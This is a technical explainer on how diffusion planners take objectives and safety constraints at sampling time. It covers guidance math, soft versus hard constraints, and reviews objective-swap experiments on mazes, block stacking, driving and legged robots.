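# Swapping Objectives and Adding Safety Constraints at Sampling Time in Diffusion Planners

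## How does a diffusion planner take its objective at sampling time?

A diffusion planner is a machine-learning system that decides how to act by generating a whole course of action at once, using the same technique as image generators. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a plausible plan remains, such as the positions of a robot arm over the next hundred moments and the motor commands to reach them. Most diffusion planners belong to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from a fixed set of recordings without experimenting in the world. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known one, Diffuser. The survey *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) still presents it as a representative example.

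Reinforcement learning usually builds the reward into a controller during training, so changing the reward means retraining the controller. Diffuser instead trains one network, the *trajectory prior*, to learn which trajectories resemble the recorded ones. The prior assigns every trajectory a probability that doesn't depend on the goal. The goal enters only when the system samples a plan, through a *guidance term*, a function that scores trajectories and steers the sampling towards high scores. An *objective swap* replaces the guidance term and leaves the prior's weights unchanged.

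Janner and colleagues value this separation because one model can serve many tasks. It also supports a safety argument, which makes three claims:

1. People can correct the system's behaviour by changing the guidance term, without retraining the prior.
2. They can add a safety rule late, after training has finished.
3. They can audit the objective separately from the network that generates the plans.

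The claim about auditing is the most open to objection, because the guidance term in many planners is a neural network, and separating a network from the rest of a system does not make it interpretable.

### Trajectories, noise and denoising

A trajectory, or plan, is a sequence of states and actions over a fixed number of future time steps. Diffuser stores it as a table with one column per time step. The upper rows hold the state (positions, speeds, joint angles) and the lower rows hold the action. In Janner and colleagues' experiments, a plan has 32 columns for a walking robot, 128 for stacking blocks, and 384 for the largest maze. Some other planners generate only states and use a second model to infer the action that leads from each state to the next. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) distinguishes both designs from diffusion policies,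 which generate actions directly from the current state. Diffusion policies predict no future states to which a rule about where the robot may go could be applied.

The training method goes back to Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, and Diffuser uses the simpler recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. The training program takes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$, picks a diffusion step $i$ at random between 1 and $N$, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, more of it for higher $i$. At step $N$ almost nothing of the recording survives. The network receives the noisy table and learns to predict the noise, by minimising

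$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i)\|^2 .$$

This formula contains no reward. Whatever the people in the recordings were trying to achieve enters the prior only through what they did.

Sampling runs in reverse, starting from a table of pure noise, $\tau^N$. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current table, a fixed formula converts that prediction into a mean $\mu$, and the sampler draws a slightly less noisy table $\tau^{i-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma^i$. Diffuser takes 20 steps for locomotion and 100 for block stacking.

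A diffusion planner uses two time indices: diffusion time $i$ for the denoising steps and plan time $t$ for the moments within the plan. Each denoising step revises every moment of the plan together. Janner and colleagues chose this over predicting one moment after another because a good next state depends on where the plan has to finish.

### The reweighted distribution

The guidance term changes which plans the sampler is likely to return. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the prior gives to a trajectory and $h(\tau)$ is a non-negative function that expresses the objective, the target is

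$$\tilde p(\tau)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\,h(\tau).$$

The new probability of a plan $\tau$ is its prior probability times $h(\tau)$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all plans sum to one. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already multiplied a trained diffusion model by a second function in this way to fill in a missing patch in a photograph of tree bark. For rewards and penalties, the usual choice is $h(\tau)=\exp(\mathcal J(\tau))$, where $\mathcal J(\tau)$ is the plan's total reward.

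Suppose a robot can reach its destination by an unsafe shortcut or by a detour, and the prior learned from the recordings assigns probability 0.9 to the shortcut and 0.1 to the detour. If we then penalize only the shortcut, the detour keeps its weight of 0.1.

| Penalty on the shortcut | $h$ for the shortcut | Shortcut weight, $0.9\times h$ | Probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
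| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0061 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000041 | 0.04% |
| 16 | 0.00000011 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001% |

No finite penalty brings the last column to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. This is the defining weakness of a *soft penalty*. If a 0.04% chance of taking the shortcut remains at each junction, a robot that draws an independent plan at each of a thousand such junctions would have about a one-in-three chance of taking the shortcut at least once.

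The effect of a penalty also depends on the prior. If the recordings had favoured the shortcut 99.9% of the time, the planner would still take it 87% of the time under a penalty of 5, so a reader can't predict the planner's behaviour from the penalty alone. Only differences in score matter, so a bonus of 5 on the detour has exactly the same effect as a penalty of 5 on the shortcut. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule that adding a constant to any bounded reward does not change the optimal policy.

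### From a reward to a shifted mean

The exponential comes from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets it out. For each time step $t$ it adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable $\mathcal O_t$, which equals 1 if that step is "optimal", and stipulates that

$$p(\mathcal O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp(r(s_t,a_t)),$$

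where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, which the shift by a constant takes care of. Multiplying over all the steps of a plan gives $\exp(\sum_t r)=\exp(\mathcal J(\tau))$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a trajectory, on the supposition that every step is optimal, as proportional to $p(\tau)\exp(\mathcal J(\tau))$. This is the reweighted distribution again. To plan is to ask what the trajectory probably looks like, given that it went well.

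Levine warns that when the world is partly random, assuming a good outcome means assuming good luck as well as good actions. One excellent outcome can dominate the value of an action even when the likely outcomes are terrible, which leads to risk-seeking behaviour. Janner and colleagues formulate their problem with deterministic dynamics, where this difficulty does not arise. Traffic is partly random, so guiding a planner towards an early arrival can favour plans in which the car pulls out and a gap happens to open.

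Sampling exactly from the reweighted distribution is intractable, so the sampler approximates it one denoising step at a time. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, go through the derivation for images, and it carries over to plans. Write $x$ for the next, slightly cleaner table. Without guidance its log-probability is $-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ plus a constant. Guidance adds $\mathcal J(x)$. If $\mathcal J$ is close to a straight line over the short distance that one step covers, then $\mathcal J(x)\approx \mathcal J(\mu)+(x-\mu)^\top g$, where $g=\nabla\mathcal J(\mu)$ is the gradient: one number per entry of the table, which gives the rate at which the score rises as that entry increases. Completing the square yields

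$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g)+\text{constant}.$$

This is a Gaussian with the same covariance as before and a mean that has moved by $\Sigma g$. With a *guidance scale* $\alpha$ to set the strength of the pull, the guided step becomes

$$\tau^{i-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+\alpha\,\Sigma^i\,\nabla\mathcal J(\mu),\;\Sigma^i\big).$$

The covariance is large while the table is mostly noise and shrinks towards the end of sampling, so a given gradient moves the plan furthest early on, before its broad shape is set. Errors in guided plans come partly from the straight-line approximation and partly from evaluating $\mathcal J$ on noisy tables. Diffuser addresses the noise by training its reward predictor on noisy trajectories. The planner in *Non-Prehensile Multi-Object Placement with Mobile Robots via Diffusion-Based Trajectory Planning* (2026) uses $\exp(-\mathcal C)$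 as its $h$, where $\mathcal C$ is a cost, and evaluates $\mathcal C$ on an estimate of the clean plan.

Dhariwal and Nichol also explain that multiplying the gradient by $\alpha$ amounts to replacing $h$ with $h^\alpha$. In the shortcut example, a scale of 2 turns a penalty of 5 into a penalty of 10. Their guidance term was a classifier, a network that estimates how likely a picture is to show a requested thing. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of around 50%, but on inspection they did not show the requested thing. Raising the scale to 10 made the pictures more realistic but less varied. Precision, the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall, the share of the real range that the generated pictures cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

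In planning, the scale is a tunable parameter. Janner and colleagues set it to 0.1 for all their tasks except one dataset for a hopping robot, where they used 0.0001. A complete description of the sampling objective therefore has to include the scale.

### The Diffuser loop

With these pieces the planning algorithm of Janner and colleagues is short. It needs the trained network, a guidance term $\mathcal J$, a scale $\alpha$ and the covariances $\Sigma^i$. Until the task ends, it repeats the following:

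1. Observe the current state $s$ and fill a table with random noise.
2. For each diffusion step, from $N$ down to 1, compute the mean $\mu$ from the network.
3. Still within that diffusion step, draw the next table from the Gaussian with the shifted mean.
4. Before moving to the next diffusion step, overwrite the first state in the table with $s$, so that the plan starts where the robot is.
5. When the table is clean, carry out the first action of the plan, and go back to 1.

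After every action, the algorithm discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one, which is called receding-horizon control. This fits the claim about correction well, since a new guidance term takes effect at the next action. It is slow, however, because each action requires a full run of denoising. Janner and colleagues sped it up by adding some noise to the previous plan and denoising it again, and found that a tenth of the usual steps was enough with little loss in performance. In their maze experiments, the robot follows one plan to the end without replanning, so a correction made halfway would not take effect until the next plan.

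The overwriting in step 4 is a second way to set an objective. Image researchers call it inpainting, their term for restoring a damaged part of a picture from what surrounds it. To set a goal, the sampler overwrites the first state of the plan with the current state and the last state with the goal, and denoising fills in a route between them. Mathematically, $h$ becomes a Dirac delta, which is infinite where the entry has the required value and zero everywhere else. This method has no gradient and no scale to tune, and changing the destination only requires new coordinates in one column. The overwritten entries match their required values exactly, but this alone does not ensure that the robot can follow the route between them.

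### Written objectives, hard constraints and learned value networks

Diffuser's experiments contain three kinds of attachment, and the safety argument fares differently with each.

A *written objective* is a formula or program that a person can read. When Diffuser stacks blocks, one of its guidance terms is a soft penalty equal to minus the sum, over the first 64 time steps, of $(c_t-1)^2$, where $c_t$ records whether the arm is touching the block. A reader can see that this term rewards early contact and does not account for, say, what the arm knocks over on the way.

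A *hard constraint* is a condition that the sampler enforces by optimisation or by projecting the plan onto a permitted one. The simplest case is overwriting the first state. In the reweighted distribution, $h$ is zero for every plan that breaks the constraint, whereas a soft penalty leaves such plans some probability. Later planners constrain whole regions rather than single entries, and some use barrier functions, which are non-negative exactly on the safe states. According to *P3* (2026), test-time constraints usually modify the sampling path or the samples themselves.

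A *learned value network* is a neural network that predicts future reward or preference. Diffuser uses one for its locomotion tasks. It has the same structure as the first half of the prior's network and is trained on the same trajectories. For block stacking, Diffuser combines the contact formula with a learned classifier that predicts whether one block rests on another. A new reward doesn't require retraining the prior, but it does require training a new value network on trajectories labeled with that reward. More recent planners rely more on learned components. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) shifts the mean using the gradients of a learned reward function and of a learned model of how the environment responds.

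Some diffusion planners build the objective into the trained network. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) describes Decision Diffuser, whose network takes the return of each recorded trajectory as an input during training. At sampling time a user can request a high return, but only the kind of return used to label the training data.

Other planners apply the objective only after denoising. They sample many plans from the prior, score each one and carry out the best. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models for *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* and found that this selection can outperform guided sampling. Some planners combine guidance with selection. The one in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates several guided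 candidates, picks the one with the highest predicted return, and replans after each step.

Selection makes it easy to swap objectives because the new objective needs no gradient, but it can only choose among plans sampled from the prior. In the shortcut example, each sampled plan has a 90% chance of taking the shortcut, so all ten candidates take it about 35% of the time, and no scoring rule can then pick the detour. *DPDP* (2026) identifies a further limit in planners that generate only states. The model that turns the chosen plan into an action is trained on the same recordings, and when several actions could produce the planned next state, it favors the one most common in the recordings. The objective ranks the plans but doesn't affect this choice of action.

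## What happened when researchers swapped the objective on one trained model?

The earliest swaps came with Diffuser. Janner and colleagues tested it in Maze2D, a set of simulated mazes where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Diffuser trained on recordings of a controller traveling between randomly chosen places, so the data cover each maze without favoring a destination. The standard test keeps the goal fixed, but they added a variant, Multi2D, that draws a new goal at the start of every episode. They ran it with the networks they had already trained, changing only the goal that the sampler writes into the last column of the plan.

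The researchers mainly compared the planner with implicit Q-learning (IQL), the best model-free method in the fixed-goal test. A model-free method learns which action to take without predicting what will happen next. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

| Maze | Diffuser, fixed goal | Diffuser, new goal each episode | IQL, fixed goal | IQL, new goal each episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 113.9 | 128.9 | 47.4 | 24.8 |
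| Medium | 121.5 | 127.2 | 34.9 | 12.1 |
| Large | 123.0 | 132.1 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| Average | 119.5 | 129.4 | 47.0 | 16.9 |

IQL lost almost two thirds of its score even though it was retrained. Janner and colleagues rebuilt its networks to take the goal as an input and trained them by relabeling, which treats a place that a recorded trajectory later reached as if it had been the goal.

Swapping the objective probably didn't cause Diffuser's ten-point rise. A conventional planner with access to the simulator's true dynamics also improved, from 16.2 to 21.5, which suggests that the random goals are a little easier on average. The result shows that changing the goal didn't hurt Diffuser's performance, but the test was an easy one for the trajectory prior because the recordings already went all over the maze.

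In the more demanding block-stacking experiment, Janner and colleagues trained one network on 10,000 simulated robot-arm demonstrations generated by a program called PDDLStream, then used it for three tasks. Scores are scaled so that 100 is a perfect execution and 0 is what random actions achieve. CQL (conservative Q-learning) is another model-free method.

| Task | Guidance term | Diffuser | CQL |
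|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tallest possible tower | None | 58.7 | 24.4 |
| Stack the blocks in a given order | Classifier and contact formula | 45.6 | 0.0 |
| Rearrange the blocks to match a reference | Classifier and contact formula | 58.9 | 0.0 |

A third method, BCQ, scored 0 on all three tasks. Both baselines had goal-conditioned versions trained for the second and third tasks, so Diffuser again outscored them without the retraining they received. Its modest average of 54.4 is good evidence that one prior can serve several tasks, but not that it can serve them reliably.

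The best-known objective swap in the field was only partly readable, because only one of its two guidance terms, the contact formula, is a written objective. The other is a classifier that learned from the same demonstrations as the prior, according to the paper's Appendix B. A user can choose in plain words which block should go where, but the classifier determines whether a plan achieves it. If the classifier misclassified two blocks leaning together as a stack, the guidance would pull plans towards leaning blocks, and a person couldn't detect the error by reading the contact formula.

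Janner and colleagues also illustrate planning with a reward function that was not used in training, but they report no score for it. In their locomotion benchmark, which later papers use for comparison, they pair each prior with a value network for a single reward and do not swap the objective.

### New rewards written as formulas

In *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) tried a swap in which the whole objective was a formula. Their planner, D-MPC, divides the prior into two diffusion models. One proposes sequences of actions, and the other predicts the states that would follow. At each step, the planner samples several action sequences, predicts their consequences, and ranks them by an objective $J$ without using gradients. It then carries out the first action of the top-ranked sequence.

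Normally $J$ is a learned value network. To introduce a new reward, Zhou and colleagues replace the ranking score with a weighted sum,

$$V=\kappa J+\tilde\kappa\tilde J,$$

in which $\tilde J$ is the average of the new reward over the steps of the plan. They tested it on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. After training on a set of mixed-quality recordings, they set $\kappa=0$ and $\tilde\kappa=1$, which removes the learned network altogether, and used the reward

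$$5\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h_t-h_{\text{target}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.0005,$$

where $h_t$ is the robot's height. The reward is sharply peaked: it is 5 at the target, about 0.4 when the robot is 0.05 off and practically nothing at 0.1. With a target of 0.9 the robot lunged forward with its head down. With 1.2 it balanced, and with 1.4 it jumped over and over.

This objective is easy to read, but it contains a height and no term for lunging or jumping. The movement came from combining the target with what the robot's body and the two diffusion models made possible. Someone who saw only the change from 1.2 to 1.4 would have struggled to predict it.

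Zhou and colleagues state that the three behaviors are absent from the recordings. Selection can only pick among plans the prior proposes, but the new behaviors probably arise because the planner chooses again at every step, and a long series of individually familiar movements can add up to something that no recording contains. The evidence is thin, since the paper shows only one example episode for each target height and gives no success rates. Diffuser could optimize the same rewards, and Zhou and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two planners.

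If $\kappa$ is above zero, the weighted sum includes both the original value network and the new formula, and the robot's choices depend on how the two are balanced. Someone auditing such a system would need the weights and the network as well as the formula. The height experiment avoided this by setting $\kappa$ to zero.

Two further experiments in the same paper show the limits of swapping the objective. In the first, Zhou and colleagues simulated a damaged foot joint without changing the objective, and D-MPC's score fell from 76.21 to 22.74. A new reward could not fix this because the model's predictions about the body were wrong. They collected 100 episodes on the damaged robot and retrained the part of the model that predicts states, but this raised the score only to 30.65. Diffuser handles states and actions in one network, and retraining that network on the same data lowered its score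 from 25.85 to 6.8.

In the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a small, fast network to imitate the planner's chosen actions, because replanning with diffusion models is slow. The network scored 65.08 on average across six locomotion datasets, less than one point below the full planner's 65.98. However, it is specific to its task and has no guidance term to replace, so a developer who chose it for speed would lose the ability to swap objectives.

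### Driving by rewards that have no gradient

Traffic rules are hard to express as smooth functions. Whether a car ran a red light is a yes-or-no matter, and a gradient can't be taken through the simulation that settles it. Yang, Su and colleagues, in *Diffusion-ES*, get around this with an evolutionary search. Their prior is a diffusion model of a car's own path over the next eight seconds. The search proceeds as follows:

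1. Sample 128 paths from the prior.
2. Score each finished path with the reward function, which can be any program.
3. Draw a new set of 128 from these, with probability proportional to $\exp(\tau R)$, where $R$ is the score and $\tau$ here is a number that sets how strongly the draw favors high scores.
4. Add a little noise to the survivors, denoise them to get plausible variations, and return to step 2.

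After 20 rounds the car follows the best path. The reward function is only given clean paths, so unlike Diffuser's reward predictor, it doesn't have to handle noisy ones.

For ordinary driving, Yang and colleagues used a hand-written reward. A program simulates how the car would follow each path, assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed, and scores the result for collisions, rule violations, progress and comfort. The planner scored 92 on nuPlan, a benchmark built from logs of real driving. PDM-Closed, a planner engineered for this benchmark that uses a similar reward, also scored 92. A diffusion policy that directly imitated human drivers scored 50. Yang and colleagues explain that a learned reward would have been difficult here because the nuPlan recordings contain no serious traffic violations. A network trained on them to predict the reward would have no examples of the events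 a safety rule is meant to prevent.

Yang and colleagues then swapped the reward. A person gives an instruction in English, and a language model writes Python code that adds or reweights terms in the driving reward. The researchers set eight tasks in scenes from the nuPlan logs, and for most of them the recordings contain no example of the maneuver. In one, the car has to weave aggressively across several lanes of dense traffic. Every planner optimized the same generated rewards over ten random seeds, with the other cars' behavior varied. Diffusion-ES had the best success rates overall. A version of PDM-Closed that could change lanes did worse on four tasks, so on the other four its engineered list of candidate paths was about as good as Diffusion-ES's learned prior.

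This is the clearest case of a swap that reached beyond the data while the objective remained readable. But the objective also includes a forecast about another driver, taken from the instruction. For "Car 3 will slow for you. Change to the right lane now," the generated program rewards following the right lane until the car gets there and changes the speed the planner expects of car 3. If car 3 doesn't slow down, the planner will have optimized its path for the wrong speed.

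The prior behind these results receives no information about the surrounding scene. Yang and colleagues also tried a prior that takes the scene as an input, but it performed significantly worse because fewer of the paths that an unusual instruction called for were plausible under it. The prior without scene information was easier to redirect, but it did not help the planner avoid other cars. The planner relied entirely on the reward function for that, which makes an error in generated code more dangerous.

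Yang and colleagues also compared their search with gradient guidance on a simpler task, keeping to a lane at a target speed, where the reward does have a gradient. The search had half the lane error of gradient guidance (0.61 versus 1.22) and a lower speed error (0.79 versus 0.96). They suspect that even a correct reward can give poor directions when the sampler applies it to half-denoised paths.

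### Why the Decision Diffuser cannot take a new reward

In each of these experiments a function enters the planner from outside. The Decision Diffuser, the planner in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, has no place to put one, because its objective is the return label, here $y$, that its network took as an input during training. The network also learned to make predictions with the label left blank, and at sampling time it combines the two noise predictions:

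$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\tau,\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(\tau,y)-\epsilon_\theta(\tau,\varnothing)\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the difference that the label makes, and it serves the same purpose as the gradient of $\mathcal J$ in Diffuser. A user can change only the label $y$ and the strength $\gamma$. If the labels recorded how far a robot walked, no value of $y$ would stand for walking quietly. To get quiet walking, someone would have to label the recordings by how loud the robot was and retrain the network.

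Zhou and colleagues therefore group the Decision Diffuser with methods that can't accept a new reward at run time. *SWAP* (2026), a paper on collision avoidance for humanoid robots, also objects that this kind of guidance requires retraining for every new label.

An intermediate design exists. Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, train a general diffusion planner and then finetune a separate copy for each objective, for example one for speed and one for saving energy. At sampling time they add up the copies' noise predictions with weights that the user chooses. The reasoning uses the reweighted distribution again. If each copy has learned $p_i(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\exp(R_i(\tau)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets how closely the copy stays to the general planner, and the weights $w_i$ sum to one, then

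$$\sum_i w_i\log p_i(\tau)=\log p(\tau)+\frac1\beta\sum_i w_iR_i(\tau)+\text{constant},$$

which is the log-probability for a planner that pursues the weighted mixture of rewards. The sum is exact for clean trajectories and approximate for the noisy ones on which the sampler works.

Users can therefore change the balance between objectives without retraining, but a new objective requires a new finetuned planner. On three of four simulated robots, TORA covered a wider range of good trade-offs across 501 weightings than the baselines trained without preference weights. On the fourth, it came just behind the best of those baselines.

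Li and colleagues also treated safety as one of the objectives. TORA stayed within the safety limit on each of six navigation tasks, but sometimes gave up a lot of reward to do so. On one drone task it earned a reward of 0.16, while a competing method that also met the limit earned 0.60. They found these settings by running a range of weightings and keeping the best one that met the limit, because no one could have worked out the safe balance from the weightings alone. The objectives themselves are encoded in the finetuned planners, where they are no easier to inspect than the plans.

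### Exchanging one value network for another

If a value network is a separate part, it should be possible to use one from another system. *Modular Diffusion Policy Training* (Chen and Fleming, 2025) tested this with DQL and IDQL, two existing diffusion policies guided by learned value networks. Chen and Fleming swapped the value networks between the two methods' diffusion models, with no further training. The mixed pairs reached a normalized reward of 0.82, compared with 0.83 for the original DQL, the better of the two methods.

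The experiment changed the value network but not the objective, since both value networks predict the same reward. Chen and Fleming suggest that new rewards could be plugged in the same way, but they leave that to future work. The pair that joins DQL's value network to IDQL's diffusion model is the better test of whether an imported network can steer, because IDQL's diffusion model learns only to imitate the recordings. DQL's diffusion model is trained partly to produce actions that its own value network rates highly, so it already favors rewarding actions before any guidance is attached.

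Chen and Fleming add a mathematical argument that a separately trained network can steer well if its gradient points roughly the same way as the ideal direction and the steps are small. They show that the network's own score increases, but whether the true reward also increases depends on the network being accurate, which they assume.

They also found that results became much steadier when they trained with one value network and sampled with a second that differed only in its random seed. The interquartile range of the variance fell by 86%, though the reward didn't rise. Their explanation is that a system guided by the same network that trained it tends to amplify that network's mistakes. They caution that their methods don't carry over to planners like Diffuser that score whole trajectories. In their experiments, networks that predict the return of a long trajectory were imprecise, and training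 them first brought little improvement.

### Swaps on real robots

Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive swaps on hardware in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*. They ran a diffusion planner on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, with ten denoising steps per plan. The objective is a weighted sum of written formulas and learned networks. After each denoising step, the sampler nudges the plan along the gradient of this sum and, if there is a hard constraint, projects the plan back into the permitted range. The sampler does this for several candidate plans at once, and the robot carries out the best one.

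Whether a term is a formula or a learned network depends largely on what the robot can sense. The robot's observations include joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of gravity, so the terms for posture, smooth movement and balance are formulas. They don't include body height, so Huang and colleagues trained a network to score it. They also trained a network to score energy use, although its training labels come from a standard formula, torque times joint speed summed over time. An auditor can therefore check the energy network more easily than most, by computing the true value and comparing it with the network's output.

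The results on the real robot were as follows:

- With the energy term, the robot used 20% less energy on a long walk at 0.6 meters per second. It moved more smoothly and lifted its feet less.
- With the height term, it lowered its body from 25 to 18 centimeters, where the paper's setup gives a target of 15. The recordings include walking at both heights but no transition from one to the other.
- With the balance terms and constraints, it withstood more blows from a 3.8-kilogram pendulum. Its success rate rose from 0.9 to 1.0 in the easy setting, from 0.8 to 1.0 in the medium one and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the hard one.
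- With a new target angle for the rear calves, it changed its whole way of walking. A nearly straight target tilted the body upwards and left most of the propulsion to the front legs, which the formula doesn't mention.

In simulation, Huang and colleagues measured how much steering and choosing among candidates each contributed to the effect. A single unguided plan had an energy penalty of 0.825. Picking the best of 100 unguided plans lowered it to 0.626, while steering a single plan with the gradient lowered it to 0.519. Combining the two methods gave 0.482. Steering one plan lowered the penalty more than choosing among 100, at least for this objective. They kept the robot's tracking of commanded speed within 97% of the baseline throughout, so it couldn't save energy just by slowing down.

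None of these swaps changed the prior's weights, but the prior had already been retrained before them. Its original recordings came from a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a static simulation. On the real robot, a planner trained on these recordings alone succeeded over ten meters 20% of the time at 0.5 meters per second and never at 1.0. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the planner in simulation and retrained the prior on the highest-return trajectories, weighting each by $\exp(R_r/T)$, where $R_r$ is its return and $T$ is a constant. The retrained planner succeeded every time at all three speeds tested.

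This matters for the claim that the objective is separate. Retraining of this kind pushes the prior from $p(\tau)$ towards $p(\tau)\exp(R_r(\tau)/T)$. When a guidance term $\lambda R(\tau)$ is then attached, the plans follow roughly

$$p(\tau)\exp\!\big(R_r(\tau)/T+\lambda R(\tau)\big).$$

Replacing $R$ does not change $R_r$. Even with every weight in the guidance term set to zero, the robot would still tend toward behavior that earned high returns in practice. The guidance term is therefore no longer the whole objective, though for walking this is harmless and probably welcome.

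Work from 2026 steers larger robot policies in similar ways. In *VLS* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, produces a differentiable reward function for the current situation, and its gradient guides a frozen diffusion policy. The method beat earlier steering methods by 31% on CALVIN and by 13% on LIBERO-PRO, two simulated benchmarks of robot manipulation. It also worked on a real Franka arm with rearranged scenes and altered instructions. *SWAP* steers its humanoids by selecting among candidates. It uses formulas for the direction the robot should face or the posture of its upper body, and these can be adjusted during operation. The safety rule, avoiding collisions, is harder to put into a formula, so a learned value network ranks the candidates. Diffuser's block stacking also used a learned component for the condition that was hardest to write down.

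The 2026 papers differ on how far steering can go. *VLS* argues that when a pretrained policy fails in a new scene, it usually has the necessary behavior already and lacks only a way to select it, so retraining is the wrong remedy. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) reports that steering can bend a policy towards a demonstration but can't supply a behavior the policy never learned. Its method combines steering with two minutes of finetuning, which it found faster and more robust than either alone. The two positions are compatible if the tasks differ. Zhou and colleagues say much the same about D-MPC as *Steertuning* does about steering, that where the recordings lack behavior relevant to a task, more data is the only real cure. A user can't tell from a reward function whether the prior can satisfy it.

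The table lists the swaps by what changed and how far the new task was from the training data. "Written" includes code that a language model produced.

| Experiment | What changed | Written or learned | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janner and colleagues, mazes | Goal position | Written | Small: recordings cover the whole maze |
| Janner and colleagues, blocks | Target arrangement | Learned classifier and written formula | Moderate: familiar blocks, new arrangements |
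| Zhou and colleagues | Target body height | Written | Large: lunging and jumping absent from the recordings |
| Yang and colleagues | Driving instruction | Written, by a language model | Large: most maneuvers absent from the recordings |
| Huang and colleagues, height | Body height | Learned | Moderate: both heights recorded, no transitions |
| Huang and colleagues, energy | Energy use | Learned from a written formula | Small: the same walking, done more efficiently |
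| Huang and colleagues, joint angles | Calf position and limits | Written, with a hard constraint | Large: some limits lie outside the demonstrations |
| Chen and Fleming | Value network for the same reward | Learned | None: no new task |
| Li and colleagues | Balance between trained objectives | Written weights on learned planners | Small: new weightings of familiar objectives |
| *VLS* | Reward for the current scene | Generated by a vision-language model | Moderate: new scenes, behaviors already in the policy |
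| *SWAP* | Heading, posture or collision avoidance | Written for the first two, learned for collisions | Small: selection among the prior's own samples |

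## How much of the plan does a new objective control?

A new objective controls less of the plan than you would expect from the formula $\tilde p(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\exp(\mathcal J(\tau))$. The sampler only approximates this distribution, so it sometimes produces plans that are unlikely under the prior and also score poorly on the objective. Even with exact sampling, the prior $p(\tau)$ remains a factor, so behavior common in the recordings stays likely unless the objective outweighs it.

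### Scoring a plan that is still noisy

The objective scores finished plans, but guidance has to act while the plan is still partly noise. At that point many different clean plans could still emerge. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the guidance should then be. They take the reweighted distribution over clean plans and add noise to it, just as training does. The probability of a noisy table $\tau^i$ becomes

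$$\tilde p(\tau^i)\;\propto\;\int q(\tau^i\mid\tau^0)\,p(\tau^0)\,e^{\mathcal J(\tau^0)}\,d\tau^0\;=\;p(\tau^i)\;\mathbb E\big[e^{\mathcal J(\tau^0)}\mid\tau^i\big],$$

where $q(\tau^i\mid\tau^0)$ is the probability that noise turns the clean plan $\tau^0$ into this table. The equality is Bayes' rule, and the expectation runs over all the clean plans that the table could resolve to, weighted by how likely the prior makes each one. The score that guidance should climb at step $i$ is therefore

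$$\mathcal J_i(\tau^i)=\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\mathcal J(\tau^0)}\mid\tau^i\big].$$

Common planners use something simpler. Diffuser trains its value network by regression to predict a clean plan's score from a noisy version of that plan. Many clean plans could produce the same noisy one, so the best prediction is their average score. Other planners skip this training, compute the average clean plan and score it.

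Suppose a noisy plan is equally likely to become a path to the left of an obstacle or one to the right. The left path scores 0 and the right path scores 4. The average of the two paths runs into the obstacle and scores −10.

| Rule | Calculation | Score of the noisy plan |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\log\big((e^0+e^4)/2\big)$ | 3.33 |
| Average score | $(0+4)/2$ | 2 |
| Score of the average plan | Path through the obstacle | −10 |

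A score affects the plan only through its gradient, which is how fast the score changes as the noisy plan changes. Let $r$ be the probability of ending up on the right. The exact score is $\log(1-r+re^4)$ and the average score is $4r$. The exact score rises almost nine times as fast as the average score when $r$ is 1%, but only half as fast when $r$ is 50%. Guidance by average score therefore pulls too weakly towards a good outcome that is still unlikely and too strongly once the outcome is likely. This is a problem for safety rules when the prior rarely takes the safe route, because the pull is then weakest relative to exact guidance and most needed. Scoring the average plan can fail completely here, because its gradient only moves the plan off the obstacle, and that could be to the left.

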